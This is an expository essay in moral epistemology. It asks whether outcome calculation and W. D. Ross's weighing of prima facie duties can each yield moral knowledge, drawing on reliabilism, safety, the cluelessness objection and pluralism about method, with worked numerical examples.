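# Whether different methods of moral judgement can each yield knowledge

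## What makes a moral judgement knowledge

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks whether people can know anything about right and wrong and, if so, how. The subject is hard partly because people reach moral verdicts in different ways. Some use outcome calculation, which means adding up the value of each act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and judging that they ought to do the act with the highest total. Others weigh duties, such as the duty to keep a promise or not to injure anybody. The British philosopher W. D. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one counts for or against an act but other duties can outweigh it. The two methods often lead to the same verdict, but the cases where they differ raise the question of whether both can be ways of knowing what is right, or only one of them, or neither.

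### True belief and knowledge

Suppose that Mira has promised to spend Saturday helping a friend move house. On Friday a food bank appeals for volunteers, and she thinks that a day there would do slightly more good. She can't decide, so she tosses a coin, taking heads to mean that she ought to keep her promise and tails to mean that she ought to go to the food bank. The coin lands heads, and she comes to believe that she ought to help her friend. Suppose also that this belief is true.

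Mira has a true moral belief, but few people would say that she knows what she ought to do. *Reliabilism*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual explanation, which is that a guesser could just as easily have guessed the opposite, so the belief is too weakly connected to the truth. This is no objection to what Mira does on Saturday. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, distinguishes two senses of "justified". An act is morally justified when the moral considerations favour it, while a belief is epistemically justified when the evidence favours it. Mira's act may be morally justified even though she has no evidence for her belief about it.

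On the traditional account, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. Mira lacks justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these three conditions are not enough, using cases in which a well-supported belief is true by luck. Bertrand Russell had given a simpler example earlier. A woman glances at a clock that reads noon and concludes that it is noon, which it is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet she does not know the time. Philosophers have since proposed various conditions to exclude this kind of luck, of which reliability and safety matter most for moral judgement.

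### Reliability

Both conditions concern a person's belief-forming method, which is the procedure or psychological process by which they arrive at a belief. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the paper that did most to make reliability central to the theory of knowledge, treats a process as something that turns inputs into beliefs. The inputs may be sensations, memories, hopes or other beliefs. A process in this sense has to be a general type, such as judging distance by eye, because only a type can have a success rate; a single judgement of a tree's distance is either right or wrong.

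The reliability of a method is the proportion of true beliefs among those it produces. Goldman noticed that the processes people ordinarily distrust, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce false beliefs, while good reasoning, memory and ordinary perception mostly produce true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that caused it. On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who watches a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better-justified belief about it than someone who glimpsed it far off, because people make fewer mistakes when they look closely and take their time. Goldman set no exact threshold for justification. He did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. But a success rate of one in two, which Mira would get by tossing a fair coin to settle a question with two answers,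 is plainly too low.

A moral method's high success rate might be a fluke. In *Knowing Right from Wrong*, reviewed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kieran Setiya argues that to yield knowledge, a method must be reliable and there must be some explanation of why it is reliable.

Reasoning calls for a second measure. Good reasoning from false premises will often end in a false conclusion, and it would be odd to blame the reasoning. Goldman therefore introduced conditional reliability, the proportion of true beliefs that a method produces when the beliefs fed into it are true. The difference matters a good deal for outcome calculation, which starts from forecasts. Imagine a calculator who reaches a true verdict 95 times in 100 when her forecasts are true, but whose forecasts are true only 60 times in 100. With false forecasts she still stumbles on the right verdict 30 times in 100. Her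 overall reliability is then

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69.

Her conditional reliability is excellent, but nearly a third of her verdicts are wrong. On Goldman's account, an inferred belief is justified only if the inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are also justified. He accepts that a person who reasons soundly from bad premises has, in one sense, done as well as anyone could expect, but he denies that this is the sense that matters for knowledge, which requires every step leading to the belief to be sound. Weighing duties also depends on inputs (Mira must be right that she made the promise), though these usually don't concern events as far in the future.

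### Safety

A method can be reliable in general but unreliable in particular surroundings. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a district full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to point at the one real barn and calls it a barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but he would have been wrong if he had pointed a little further along. Many philosophers conclude that he does not know. A belief is safe when it could not easily have been false in cases similar to the actual one, and Henry's belief is not safe. Neither is the belief of the woman with the stopped clock, since looking a few minutes earlier or later would have misled her.

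Applying this to morality takes some care, because many philosophers hold that basic moral principles, if true, could not have been false. A belief in such a principle would then be safe no matter how foolishly someone arrived at it. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, also in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an arithmetical version of the problem. Someone with no calculator tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin toss selects the multiplication, which is necessarily correct, but the person obviously does not know it. Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard both address the problem by also considering the other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced, which here include the false belief about division.

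Mira's case needs the same remedy. In every nearby situation where her coin lands heads, she has still made the promise and her belief is still true. But in the nearby situations where it lands tails, she believes the opposite and is wrong.

In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) considers the objection that nobody knows slavery to be wrong, because anyone who had grown up in a society that accepted slavery would have thought it permissible. He replies that anyone brought up among flat-earthers would have believed that the earth is flat, yet we still know its shape. Possible errors destroy knowledge only when they are close, and he thinks both of these are remote. That seems a fair answer to the general objection. It helps less with a student who weighs duties this year but would have calculated outcomes if she had chosen a different course, because that alternative is close.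 Williamson also accepts that there may be no way to say how similar a case must be without already relying on judgements about who knows what. So safety explains rather well why a coin toss doesn't yield knowledge, but two people who disagree about whether the student knows will probably also disagree about which cases are close.

### What the knower must be aware of

A woman on a crowded platform recognises a man she last saw at school. If her companion asks how she can tell, she has no answer, or only one that would fit many other men on the platform. But she is very rarely wrong about faces. Does she know who he is?

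Externalists can readily say that the woman knows. They hold that what turns true belief into knowledge may lie outside the believer's awareness, so the accuracy of her face recognition can make her belief knowledge whether or not she has ever thought about it. Internalists hold that what turns true belief into knowledge must be available to the believer. Strict internalists require her to have it in mind at the time, while milder ones require only that she could find it by reflection. *Moral Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that even this may not require her to put it into words. A mild internalist might therefore grant that the woman knows, because she is aware of a strong sense of familiarity and remembers that it seldom misleads her.

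The externalist David Copp compares moral judgement to recognising banknotes. Most people can tell a dollar bill when they see one, though they have little grasp of the economic and legal facts that make it a dollar bill, and Copp thinks it preposterous to deny that their beliefs about dollar bills are justified. He holds that people, or at least the best of them, have a similarly reliable sensitivity to right and wrong. Internalists cite Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a perfectly accurate power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly but for no reason he is aware of, that the President is in New York. BonJour and many of his readers think Norman is not justified in believing this.

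I think most people react differently to the two examples because the woman on the platform has a long record of success and Norman, as far as he can tell, has none. Moral judgement falls between the two cases. People have a lifetime's practice at it, but nobody confirms their verdicts the way the old schoolfriend confirms the woman's by turning round when he hears his name. Williamson argues that internalist requirements raise no special difficulty for morality in any case, since a firm moral conviction that fits with the person's other beliefs may be as good, from the inside, as any belief can be. If he is right, any threat peculiar to moral knowledge must come from doubts about reliability.

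### Whether there is anything to know

All of this assumes that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, and that some of them are true. Most work on moral knowledge assumes the same, often openly. Williamson argues only that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. *Moral Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that moral knowledge involves justified true belief, and notes that this excludes anyone who denies that moral claims can be true or false.

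Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. A. J. Ayer defended an early, blunt version of this view in 1936. He held that telling a man he acted wrongly in stealing money is saying that he stole it and showing disapproval. On that view there is no moral knowledge, because there is nothing to be right about, although some attitudes may still be more reasonable than others. Later expressivists can speak of true moral beliefs, and perhaps of reliable ones, if calling a moral claim true only means endorsing it. But when they call a method reliable, they are endorsing its verdicts, not comparing them with a moral reality.

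The error theorist agrees with the realist that moral judgements are beliefs about moral facts, but denies that such facts exist. On this view, every belief that some act is right or wrong is false, so calculating outcomes and weighing duties both have zero reliability.

For relativists, by contrast, moral knowledge is almost too easy to get. If an act is right whenever it accords with the norms of one's society, then, as Sayre-McCord observes, finding out what is right is a matter of sociology. A member of a society that puts promises first could know that Mira should help her friend, while a member of a society that counts only outcomes could know that she should not. G. E. Moore objected in 1912 that two such people obviously disagree, yet relativism implies that they don't, since each is talking about a different society. A relativist can reply that their disagreement is one of attitude,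 but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that this gives up the claim that each knows something the other denies.

### When two methods disagree

If there are moral truths, showing that one method can yield knowledge of them does not show that both can. Someone might trust calculation and dismiss intuitions about duty as prejudice, or the reverse. Even if both can yield knowledge, that does not settle whether each verdict still counts as knowledge when the methods conflict.

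If two methods answer the same 100 yes-or-no moral questions and disagree on 30, exactly one method is wrong on each of those 30. They therefore make at least 30 errors between them, and at least one method makes 15 or more. Both could still be fairly good. If the errors divide evenly and there are no others, each method is right on 85 of the 100 questions, which might well be enough for knowledge. On the 30 disputed questions, however, each is right only 15 times, no better than a coin toss. Whether a verdict on a disputed question comes from a method that is right 85 per cent or 50 per cent of the time depends on how broadly one describes the method. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

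Conflict between methods is easy to mistake for conflict between moral theories. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a way of finding out, or deciding, what to do. According to act utilitarianism, for instance, an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative open to the agent. Critics objected that nobody could live by this theory because the calculations are too long and the future is too uncertain. R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these objections apply to act utilitarianism only as a decision procedure, not as a criterion of rightness. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that people who judge acts by their consequences should recommend a decision procedure made up largely of rules.

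Mira is a good candidate for such a procedure. She dislikes carrying furniture and likes the people at the food bank, and both feelings may influence her estimate of how much good she would do there. Even if only outcomes make an act right, she might find the right act more often by keeping her promises than by calculating. A proof of act utilitarianism would therefore not show that calculating outcomes yields knowledge, and a person could know what to do by weighing duties even if duties were not what fundamentally made acts right. Utilitarians would still need some calculation, because someone has to find out that keeping promises tends to have the best results, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without adding up outcomes at some point.

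## How outcome calculation and the weighing of duties reach a verdict

On her way to have coffee with a friend, Mira sees a stranger who has fallen off his bicycle and is badly hurt. If she stops, she will miss the coffee. Almost everyone would say she ought to stop, including someone who calculates outcomes and someone who weighs duties. But these two reach that verdict by different steps and are liable to different mistakes.

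### Calculating outcomes

A calculator needs four things before she can start: a list of the acts open to her, the possible outcomes of each act, the probability of each outcome if she does that act, and a value for each outcome. She multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products. If an act has n possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values v₁ to vₙ, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

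Suppose that stopping has a 0.8 chance of preventing a 100-unit loss to the stranger, and that keeping the appointment is worth 5 units.

| Act | Outcome | Probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The stranger avoids the loss | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| Stop | Stopping makes no difference | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the appointment | The friends have coffee | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

The totals are 80 and 5, so Mira ought to stop. (She should not also take the 5 units of lost coffee away from the 80, because the other total already includes them.)

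Her estimates could be badly wrong without changing this verdict, since the coffee would come out ahead only if the chance of helping fell below 0.05. Overlooking an option can be a more serious error. Suppose an ambulance would prevent the loss with a probability of 0.78 if she telephoned for one and walked on. Telephoning would then score 0.78 × 100 + 5 = 83, which is higher than 80, but she would not discover the missing option by checking her original sum.

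The values are harder to get right than the probabilities. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how much good it produces. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 13 Williams, "A Critique of Utilitarianism"* points out, this requires them to identify what is good before they know what is right. Better forecasts won't help them do that. The chapter *Consequentialism, ignorance, and uncertainty* distinguishes two things ordinary people don't know: all the consequences of their acts, and how to assess all the possible ones.

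Whether Mira can know her verdict also depends on what it means. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, starts from the standard statement of objective consequentialism, that a right act is one that has the best consequences. If Mira's verdict means that stopping will have the best consequences, it is false one time in five, because stopping will then achieve nothing and she would have done better to have her coffee. If it means only that stopping has the highest expected value, it is true whenever her inputs are right. Even with a 0.1 chance of helping, stopping would have an expected value of 10 units against 5 for the coffee, although the coffee would turn out better nine times in ten. Mira could then know that stopping had the higher expected value, but she could hardly know that it would have the better outcome, since it probably wouldn't.

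### Weighing duties

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) says that people usually keep a promise only because they made it, thinking mostly about the past and seldom about the total consequences. He concludes that there are several kinds of prima facie duty and gives a list that he does not claim is complete.

Duties of fidelity come from promises, including implicit ones, such as the promise not to lie that people make by joining a conversation. Someone who has wronged another person has a duty of reparation, and someone who has received a service has a duty of gratitude. Duties of justice require people to prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve. People also have duties of beneficence, because they can make others better off, and of self-improvement, because they can improve their own character and understanding. The remaining duty is non-maleficence,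 or not injuring others, which Ross thought distinct from beneficence and more binding.

Each of these duties rests on a definite circumstance, and a person recognises the duty by noticing that circumstance and seeing that it counts. Mira has agreed to meet her friend, which gives her a duty of fidelity. She could relieve the stranger's suffering, which gives her a duty of beneficence. Ross held that general principles such as "promises count" are self-evident, but he did not think they settle what to do when two of them conflict. Mira has to study the situation as fully as she can until she reaches what he called a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing and therefore her duty proper.

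Ross discussed nearly the same case. He would break an appointment made for some trivial purpose if he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He would do so because relieving distress was more of a duty in those circumstances, not because it produced more good. He also thought that the promise would still count after he broke it, so he would feel some compunction and owe it to his friend to make up for the broken appointment. Outcome calculation has no direct equivalent of this. Someone using it may apologise if an apology will do some good, but once she has compared 80 with 5, she gives the smaller number no further weight.

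Ross compares prima facie duties to physical forces. Each force tends to move a body in some direction, and the body's actual movement depends on all of them together. The comparison helps only up to a point, because Ross has no rule for adding duties as physicists do for adding forces. He thinks the final judgement is more like judging how beautiful a poem is as a whole, which nobody works out by reasoning from a list of its merits and defects. As rough guidance, he says that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services all carry a good deal of weight, and that people should not in general kill one person to keep another alive. For the rest, he quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

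This may seem like a refusal to describe a method, but Ross replies that his rivals are no better off. The main rival theory is ideal utilitarianism, G. E. Moore's view that an act is right if it produces the most good, and that pleasure is only one of several goods. An ideal utilitarian who has to choose between producing some knowledge and producing some pleasure can also rely only on an opinion about which is the greater good.

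The reply is good, but it does not make the two methods quite equal. Someone who calculates outcomes and decides that an afternoon's pleasure is worth 5 units is committed to using that figure tomorrow, and other people can catch her if she changes it to get the answer she wants. Someone who weighs duties and treats two broken promises differently can nearly always defend this by pointing to some difference between the cases. However, if the person calculating outcomes chose the wrong value, she will be consistently wrong.

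Weighing duties can go wrong before the weighing starts. If the injured man once pulled Mira out of a river and she fails to recognise him, she overlooks a duty of gratitude. The oversight would do no harm here, since that duty also favours stopping, but it might if two people needed help and she could help only one. She may also believe in a duty that does not exist, perhaps because she has the wrong day for the coffee. Even if she identifies every duty correctly, she may misjudge which is the most pressing.

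### A promise against a slightly greater good

To show that the two methods can conflict, Ross imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while another act would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom the promiser has promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. Each outcome has a probability of 1, so the calculator compares 1,000 with 1,001 and concludes that the promiser ought to break the promise. Ross thinks the promiser ought to keep it, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

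Ross then changes the case so that the same person benefits either way. He has promised someone a particular benefit worth 1,000 units, but he could do something else for that person worth 1,001. He still thinks he should do what he promised. Fairness between two people cannot explain this, since only one person stands to benefit, so he must think the promise itself matters.

Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises and breaking one weakens it. Suppose that keeping this promise adds 20 units of good in that way and breaking it destroys 30. The totals become 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 for keeping it and 1,001 − 30 = 971 for breaking it, so both methods again favour keeping it. Ross answers with a case in which the other act produces more immediate good. If it produced 1,051 units, its total would be 1,051 − 30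 = 1,021, and a utilitarian would have to break the promise for a single extra unit. Ross can construct a case like this whatever figures she chooses for the effects on trust. He also asks his readers to imagine two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect anybody's trust in promises, but Ross doubts that anyone who has thought about what a promise is would say that the duty has disappeared.

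A calculator can also avoid this result by counting a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself. If she values it at minus 50, the totals are 1,000 for keeping the promise and 951 for breaking it, so she keeps it. Hilary Greaves observes in *Cluelessness* (2016) that almost any moral theory can be written as a set of values in this way, if the values may differ from one agent to another. But the calculator then has to explain why she chose 50. If she chose it because breaking a promise for one extra unit seemed wrong to her, she reached her verdict by weighing duties and did the sum afterwards.

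In real life, nobody could measure a difference in good of one part in a thousand. Ross himself says he is only supposing that goods come in definite amounts, and he says nobody can assign them exact figures with any confidence. If Mira's estimates could be off by even 1 per cent, she can't tell which of the two acts produces more good. She would notice a conflict only if the difference were larger, say 1,000 units against 1,200, and Ross doesn't say how large the difference must be before she should break the promise. The example therefore shows that the two methods sometimes give different verdicts, but not how often.

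### Probable opinion

Ross thought that the belief that a particular act is actually right is "probable opinion" rather than knowledge, and that the sense of duty that produces it is "highly fallible". He counted a statement as knowledge only if it was self-evident or followed validly from self-evident premises, and he thought that such beliefs met neither condition. They are not self-evident because an act usually has features that count for it and features that count against it, and people who notice both are aware that they are taking a moral risk. They don't follow from the general principles either, because there is no principle for combining, for instance, a benefit to someone who has helped us with a harm to someone who has not.

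W. D. Ross argues that although people can never be sure what their duty is, they are more likely to do it if they think carefully than if they act on a whim. He compares this to pursuing their own advantage, where they can't be sure what will benefit them in the long run but still do better by estimating it carefully.

Ross gives another reason for doubt, unrelated to weighing. Any act will probably help to cause good or harm to many people over time, so the agent doesn't know everything that counts for or against it. He mentions this almost in passing, but it has since become one of the main objections to outcome calculation.

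### Consequences that nobody can foresee

James Lenman put the objection forward in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in nine steps. It begins with acts that affect which people will exist, such as killing someone who would have had children, or saving that person's life. These acts plausibly have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, and so do the many apparently trivial acts that help to bring them about. The consequences people can foresee are tiny by comparison. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. Hitler's starting the Holocaust dramatically affected who was later born, so on Lenman's argument a consequentialist could hardly tell whether it was wrong. Since everybody can tell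 that it was, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves accepts much of this. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and a delay of a few seconds at conception would produce a different child, who would go on to do different things. She rejects two replies to the problem. J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond, but the difference between one child's life and another's matters far more than the help in crossing the road, and the effects reach more people in each generation. Others suggest that the good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves replies that chance effects cancel only roughly, and that the imbalance tends to grow with the square root of their number. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, 100 effects leave an average imbalance of about 8 units, and 10,000 leave one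 of about 80. She concludes that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better consequences than another.

This means we can't know which act will turn out best, but Greaves thinks we can still judge expected value. Suppose that stopping for the cyclist might lead, through a long chain of delays, to the birth of a dictator in the next century. Walking on might do so too, and Mira has no reason to think either more likely. If she gives both the same small probability, the expected harm lowers both totals equally, and stopping is still ahead by 75 units. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, a human life is no less valuable when other lives are also at stake.

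Lenman had anticipated the appeal to equal probabilities. It relies on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them, and this principle can lead to contradictions. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from her shelf and knows only that its cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half. If they are ten colours, including red, it is one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers need some version of it to interpret their trials, and she thinks it obvious that two exactly parallel stories about a dictator deserve equal probability. She admits that she can't say exactly how the principle should be restricted. But anyone who thought that stopping was nine times as likely as walking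 on to produce the dictator would surely need to explain why.

Greaves is less confident about cases in which the stories are not parallel. Charity evaluators recommend giving money for mosquito nets because the nets prevent children from dying of malaria. Preventing those deaths also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not mirror images, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Being unable to decide between the arguments is no reason to give each side a probability of one half. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than she believes.

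We can describe the donor's state of mind with a range of probabilities. Suppose that giving the money beats keeping it by 40 units on some sets of probabilities that her evidence allows, and loses by 25 on others. Greaves considers three rules. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative does better on every set of probabilities in the range, so it permits both giving and keeping. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative does better on any set, so it forbids both. Greaves finds a third rule most promising, on which there is no determinate fact about whether either act is permissible. This may explain why people find such decisions uncomfortable. It would also mean that the donor could not know that giving was permissible, however carefully she thought. Greaves does not insist on this result. She notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has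 much the same structure, and most people manage these decisions without feeling paralysed.

Several later writers have tried to show how consequences can still guide choices. Joanna Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to adopt strategies based on them. Mira might then follow a general practice of helping injured strangers without tracing the effects of helping this one. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop ways to set aside the consequences one is clueless about. Roughly, a donor could then count the deaths that the nets prevent and leave out the effects on population. That seems a sensible way to decide, but she learns only which act is better with those effects left out, and she may still have no idea which is better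 overall.

Other replies defend the theory without trying to reduce the ignorance. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in an external world. Joe Slater, writing in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026, suggests that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance, which would not make their theory false. He adds that they can still judge "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out vast, wide-ranging effects. Ross's promise, with every other consequence stipulated to be equal, is close to one. But people who want to know what they ought to do are rarely in a closed scenario, and the truth of a theory they can't apply would be little comfort to them.

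### Less certainty or no knowledge

Ross's admission that judgements of duty are only probable opinion is less damaging than it sounds, because he counts a claim as knowledge only if it is self-evident or deducible from something self-evident. By that standard, nobody knows where they left their keys. If a sufficiently reliable method can produce knowledge, as Goldman's account allows, then Mira may know that she ought to stop even though she could be mistaken.

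The implications of his passing remark about distant effects are harder to limit. Ross held that the right act is the one Mira would see as her duty if she knew everything, and he agreed that consequences help to determine what that is. If the unforeseeable effects of an act are as large as Greaves thinks, they will often outweigh a promise, and someone who weighs duties will know little more about which act is right in this sense than someone who calculates outcomes. Greaves makes the same point, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Ross could avoid this problem by saying that people ought to do what their evidence supports, but he considered that view and rejected it as an unsatisfactory compromise.

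Calculators can make this move more easily, because many of them already judge acts by expected value. They can't claim to know which act will turn out best, but they can still know which has the higher expected value in a case like Mira's, if Greaves is right about parallel stories and their values are correct. They may not know which act has the higher expected value in the case of the mosquito nets.

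Ross, however, stipulates what every consequence in his promise example will be worth, so ignorance about the future does not explain the disagreement over it. Someone who could foresee every consequence would still have to decide how much a promise counts.

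## The view that any reliable method can yield moral knowledge

Someone who calculates outcomes and someone who weighs duties may disagree about Ross's promise and still agree that Mira ought to stop for the injured cyclist. Pluralists about method think both may know this. They hold that a method can yield moral knowledge if it leads to true verdicts often enough, whether it consists of adding up outcomes, weighing duties or something else. The case for pluralism draws on several philosophers, most of whom were writing about knowledge in general or moral knowledge as a whole rather than comparing these two methods.

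### One standard for every method

Goldman compared his theory of justified belief with utilitarianism. The act-utilitarian criterion explains rightness without moral terms, and Goldman wanted to explain justification without terms such as "good grounds", which already presuppose it. His explanation therefore mentions only the process that produced a belief and how often that process leads to the truth. It names no particular methods, so it doesn't favour calculating outcomes over weighing duties, or the reverse.

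Outcome calculation starts from other beliefs, including every probability and value in Mira's table and the principle that people ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. On Goldman's account, her verdict is justified only if the calculation is conditionally reliable and those beliefs are justified too. Conditional reliability requires little more than competent arithmetic, but true inputs are harder to get. Good evidence that stopping has a 0.8 chance of helping may justify Mira's verdict, but if the real chance is below 0.05, the verdict is wrong even if her arithmetic is flawless. To know what she ought to do, she needs inputs that are true or close enough to the truth.

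Each input must also have come from a reliable process, and the chain has to end in processes that don't start from beliefs. Mira's forecast about the cyclist can end in what she sees and remembers. It is less obvious where her values end. She may infer that the injury is worth 100 units from a belief about how bad pain is, but eventually she will reach a belief about value that she did not infer from anything. Some reliable process must have produced that belief, and it can't have been outcome calculation, which always needs values to start with. So if only calculation yielded moral knowledge, a calculator would have no justified values to calculate with.

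People who weigh duties also start from beliefs. They have no formula for getting from those beliefs to a verdict, but Goldman's account doesn't require one. A farmer may judge a bullock's weight from its length, girth and breed and be right nearly every time, without being able to say how she combines these. Similarly, people with true beliefs about the promises, injuries and debts in a case may usually reach the right verdict. If they do, weighing duties is conditionally reliable.

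On this view, whether a belief is justified depends on the process that actually caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Arthur, who has two justified beliefs that together entail a conclusion, but who believes the conclusion only because he hopes it is true, so his belief in it is not justified. Mira would be in Arthur's position if she had decided to skip the coffee because she was tired of her friend, and then added up the outcomes to reassure herself.

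### Errors that are too distant to matter

Williamson gives pluralists a way to defend particular verdicts without working out a success rate for moral judgement in general. Suppose someone correctly believes that it is wrong to torture a political prisoner. Safety requires only a little more than truth, because the close cases are a small part of all possible cases. Williamson therefore thinks that anyone who grants that such beliefs are true has no special reason to deny that they are safe. Someone who correctly believes that the torture is wrong is not usually close to believing anything like the opposite.

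Williamson compares knowing that slavery is wrong to knowing that the earth is round. Critics may object that the comparison is unfair, because people who believe in a round earth rely on real experts, while people in a flat-earth society would rely on cranks. Williamson replies that the flat-earth society could have respected experts too, with abstruse explanations of why a round earth is impossible. We call them pseudo-experts because we already know that the earth is round. He sees no reason why someone who knows that slavery is wrong should not likewise regard a society that accepts it as morally less advanced, and treat the possibility of sharing its error as distant. Critics who rule this out have already assumed that nobody knows that slavery is wrong.

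This is a good reply to the critics, but slaveholders could have used it too. They could have called the abolitionists morally backward and dismissed the possibility of growing up among them as too distant to matter. Their belief that slavery was permissible was false, so it was not safe, but they could not have discovered this by considering how distant the alternatives seemed. Williamson's argument therefore defends moral knowledge where people have it, but does not help them check whether they do.

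Safety also suits pluralism because a method can be safe on some questions and unsafe on others. Someone who weighs duties might be safe from error about promises between friends but not about taxation. Someone who calculates consequences might be safe about the injured cyclist but not about mosquito nets, because of the nets' effects on population. Each method could then yield knowledge in the cases where it could not easily go wrong, though deciding how to group those cases raises the generality problem again.

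Williamson thinks that everyday moral knowledge depends largely on recognitional capacities, which are learned abilities to tell that an act is wrong without reasoning step by step. Some philosophers consider these capacities hopelessly unreliable and trust a theory such as utilitarianism instead. He says these philosophers pose little threat to his argument because they too believe that people can find out what is right. His conclusion requires only one of these methods to work, and he does not argue that both do, so a pluralist needs more than his argument provides.

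### Learning what is wrong from experience

In his review of Sarah McGrath's *Moral Knowledge* (2019), Phillips (2020) explains her working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, which is knowledge based on experience. They can also fail to acquire it, or lose it, in all the same ways. McGrath concentrates on the points where this hypothesis looks weakest and does not try to prove it systematically.

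Testimony is one of these. People learn most of their geography from others, but many philosophers think it odd to learn right and wrong that way. Williamson, who also defends moral testimony, imagines a trusted colleague who says she saw a job candidate behave obnoxiously but can't give details because of confidentiality. Many people would take her word for it. They would then hold a moral belief they had reached without calculating outcomes or weighing duties.

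Observation seems a less likely source, because nobody can see wrongness the way they see colour. McGrath replies with an example that Phillips finds persuasive. A person believes that some kind of behaviour is seriously wrong, and also that an acquaintance is too decent to do anything seriously wrong regularly. She then discovers that the acquaintance regularly behaves this way. Depending on the details, she may reasonably become less confident that the behaviour is wrong.

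Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose Mira is 70 per cent confident that telling small lies to spare people's feelings is seriously wrong. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance that her grandmother would regularly tell such lies if they were seriously wrong, and a 0.4 chance if they weren't. She learns that her grandmother tells them all the time. Her confidence that they are seriously wrong should now be

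(0.70 × 0.1) ÷ (0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.4) = 0.07 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.37.

An ordinary observation has nearly halved her confidence in a moral belief, but only because she already thought her grandmother was a decent person, which is itself a moral belief. Phillips observes that the evidence is in this sense indirect. Kornblith makes a related criticism in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?* He says that examples like this one can't explain where moral knowledge originally comes from, because they begin with people who already have plenty of moral beliefs.

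Kornblith suggests that people may have a native capacity for detecting unfairness. If someone serving a pie gives everyone else a modest slice and takes a huge one for himself, the other diners see at once that this isn't fair. Even if this capacity is fallible, it might be reliable in ordinary surroundings and produce a good deal of knowledge, which people could then extend by reflection. It would also reveal only moral facts, so moral knowledge would have sources beyond the ones that McGrath takes from empirical knowledge. Kornblith thinks that psychologists have to find out whether people have such a capacity. A pluralist can accept either result, since neither would restrict moral knowledge to a single method.

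### Whether all knowledge has the same basis

Goldman allows any number of methods but applies one standard to all of them. Zangwill (2020), in *Epistemic Pluralism*, doubts that there is a single standard. Writing about knowledge in general, he asks what connects a belief to the fact it is about when someone knows that fact. When people see a giraffe at the zoo, the giraffe causes their belief that it is in front of them. Nothing in the future can cause a belief today, so knowledge of the future needs a less direct connection, such as a present cause of both the belief and the later event. Mathematical knowledge may need no causal connection. Zangwill concludes that what makes a belief knowledge can differ greatly from one belief to another, and that philosophers should stop looking for a feature common to all cases.

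Zangwill denies that reliability is the common element. He imagines a world of cardboard cars in which a demon turns a car into a real one whenever a certain person looks at it and turns it back when she looks away. She believes that each car she looks at is real, and she is right every time, but Zangwill thinks she does not know this.

Zangwill also argues from what knowledge does for people. Someone who knows the road to Larissa can guide travellers there again and again, so knowledge often explains why people are reliable. But people can be reliable for many reasons, and he infers that knowledge probably has many bases too. This inference is rather weak, since salt is sodium chloride whether it comes from a mine or from seawater. Zangwill claims only that his conclusion is plausible, and he allows that knowledge might have a single nature despite its different bases.

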